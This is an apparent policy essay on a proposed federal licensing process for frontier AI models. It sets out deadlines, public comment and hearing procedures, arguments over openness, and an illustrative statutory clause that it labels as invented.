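The 75-day and 150-day deadlines come from adding up the lengths of the steps, starting from the day the Secretary receives a complete application (day 0). Each length is an assumption except the comment period, which the proposed text sets.

| Step | Comment only: finished by day | With a contested hearing: finished by day |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary tests the model and publishes a draft decision | 30 | 30 |
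| Comments and hearing requests close | 60 | 60 |
| Developer and agency staff reply to hearing requests | – | 67 |
| Panel decides which disputes to hear | – | 74 |
| Parties exchange documents | – | 88 |
| Parties file written testimony and rebuttals | – | 109 |
| Panel questions witnesses | – | 114 |
| Panel decides the disputed facts | – | 135 |
| Secretary completes the answers to comments and issues the final decision | 75 | 150 |

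The hearing schedule is demanding, about as fast as the NRC's Expedited track for narrow changes and much faster than its 262-day Standard track.

The American AI Security Act would allow 30 days for a review and, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*, a single 30-day extension. The comment-only timeline is 45 days longer than the basic review and 15 days longer than the extended one. If the Secretary also needed 60 days to test the model, the two AI timelines would grow to 105 and 180 days.

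Frontier models can lose their lead in less time than this. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index, found that 17 models led the index after GPT-4 and up to June 2026, for a median of 49 days. Epoch counted any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer without the smallest changes. Still, its list of the longest leads shows only three models after GPT-4 that led for more than 75 days, and none that reached 100.

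If a 75-day licensing process delayed every developer's releases equally, the gaps between releases would stay the same, and each model would lead for as long as it would have without the law. The process therefore would not make every licensed model obsolete by the time it was released. But the public would get each model later, and developers would lose ground to any foreign competitor that did not need a license.

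The contested hearing is the greater competitive problem, because it could delay one developer by another 75 days while its rival went through only the comment period. The extra delay is longer than the median lead, so the rival would have a strong reason to request a hearing or pay someone else to do it. Requiring people who request a hearing to submit evidence and disclose their funding would help. Allowing limited deployment from day 75 would probably help more, because the rival would gain less from the delay.

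### The case for keeping the public out of single decisions

Speed is the most obvious reason to leave the public out. In the comment-only timeline, taking and answering comments accounts for 45 of the 75 days, and those days would also delay models that find software flaws or help doctors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a frontier training run as lengthy, expensive and preceded by a lot of planning, so developers could reduce the effect by planning for the comment period too. The decision would still take 45 days longer than it would without comments, so the public's contribution has to justify the delay.

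Openness could also be dangerous. A safety case might describe how a model came close to helping someone make a weapon, and a well-meaning commenter might publish a way around its safeguards. Redaction, confidential comments and protective orders would deal with much of this but not all of it, because the public version might contain the least detail about the most important tests. For biological weapons, the public might learn little more than that the government had tested the model and it had passed.

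Another objection is that few outsiders know enough to help. Representative Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, has argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He is probably right, but a commenter only has to add something the government missed. One researcher with a reproducible test could do that, even if most other comments were useless.

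Opponents of participation would say that the public should comment on general standards instead, as the FRONTIER Act allows. People could then debate how much risk is acceptable once, with time to think, rather than for every model. Many arguments belong there, including those about jobs or the pace of AI development. But the researcher's evidence concerns one model, which may not have existed when the Secretary wrote the standards.

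Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed another way to bring in outsiders. Under her National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not introduced as a bill, AI companies would need federal charters and have to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. A board member could see far more than a commenter and object much earlier. But the other directors could outvote the advocate every time, and the advocate could not easily make the company's confidential test results public.

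These objections are stronger against the hearing than against the comment period. Comments would add a known number of days, and the Secretary could ignore the poor ones. A hearing costs more and invites tactical use, so the clause limits it to supported disputes about facts that matter to the decision. If Congress thought even that too slow, it could instead use the 1978 fuel law's form of public hearing, which allows questions, but the decision would then no longer rest only on evidence the researcher could see.

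### The whole clause

**Illustration only. This text is invented and is not a bill before Congress. Other sections would have to define terms such as "covered AI model" and "acceptable risk."**

> **(a) License.** No person may deploy a covered AI model without a license from the Secretary. The Secretary shall issue a license on finding that the applicant's safety case shows acceptable risk, but only after completing the steps in subsections (b) through (g) for that model. Subsections (h) and (i) contain the only exceptions. A court shall set aside a license if the Secretary skipped a step, unless the error was harmless.
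>
> **(b) Comment and hearing.** Any person may comment in writing for 30 days. If a comment requests a hearing and raises a genuine dispute about a material fact, with supporting evidence, the Secretary shall hold a hearing on the record on that dispute. Sections 554, 556 and 557 of title 5, United States Code, govern the hearing, despite the exceptions in section 554(a). A panel of three, at least two of them with relevant technical expertise, shall preside.
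>
> **(c) Participants.** A person need not show that the license would injure them in order to comment, request a hearing or become a party. The Secretary shall admit as a party anyone whose request meets subsection (b). The request shall state who is paying for it. The applicant or anyone who commented may ask a federal court of appeals to review the final decision within 60 days.
>
> **(d) Publication.** The Secretary shall publish the application, the test results, the proposed license conditions and a public version of the safety case, omitting only trade secrets and details that would materially help someone cause serious harm. The public version shall summarize each omission. The outcome of a safety test is not a trade secret. During the comment period, the applicant shall give qualified outside researchers supervised access to the model. A commenter may file hazardous details confidentially.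 The panel may show omitted material to a party's expert under a protective order.
>
> **(e) Timing.** The Secretary shall publish the application and the public version of the safety case on receiving them. The comment period begins when the Secretary has tested the model and published a draft decision with reasons. If the Secretary later relies on important new evidence, any person may comment on it for 10 more days.
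>
> **(f) Issues.** The Secretary may not exclude any issue material to the decision, including the accuracy of the safety case, the adequacy of tests and safeguards, foreseeable misuse and safer ways to deploy the model. A regulation may settle a general issue, but any person may show that it does not fit the model.
>
> **(g) Answers.** Before issuing a license, the Secretary shall publish a written answer to every comment that, if correct, could change the decision or a license condition. The Secretary may answer similar comments together.
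>
> **(h) Updates and emergencies.** (1) This section applies to a modified model unless the Secretary publishes a finding that the change could not significantly increase a dangerous capability, create a new kind of serious harm or weaken a safeguard. After notice and comment, the Secretary may license a class of changes that meet this test. (2) The Secretary may license a model without waiting for comments only if delay would probably cause death, serious injury or major damage to essential services. The Secretary may not delegate this decision. The license shall expire after 60 days and cover only a deployment that the applicant can withdraw. The Secretary shall open the comment period within 7 days.
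>
> **(i) Deadline.** The Secretary shall decide within 75 days of receiving a complete application, or within 150 days if there is a hearing. The Secretary may extend either period once, by up to 30 days, for published reasons. An application is complete on filing unless the Secretary lists what is missing within 10 days. Missing a deadline does not grant the license, but the applicant or anyone who commented may ask a court to order a decision. If only the hearing and the final decision remain, the Secretary may license a limited deployment that the applicant can withdraw.
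>
> **(j) No waiver.** The Secretary may add to the public's rights under this section but may not waive, shorten or narrow them by rule, order, policy statement or guidance.
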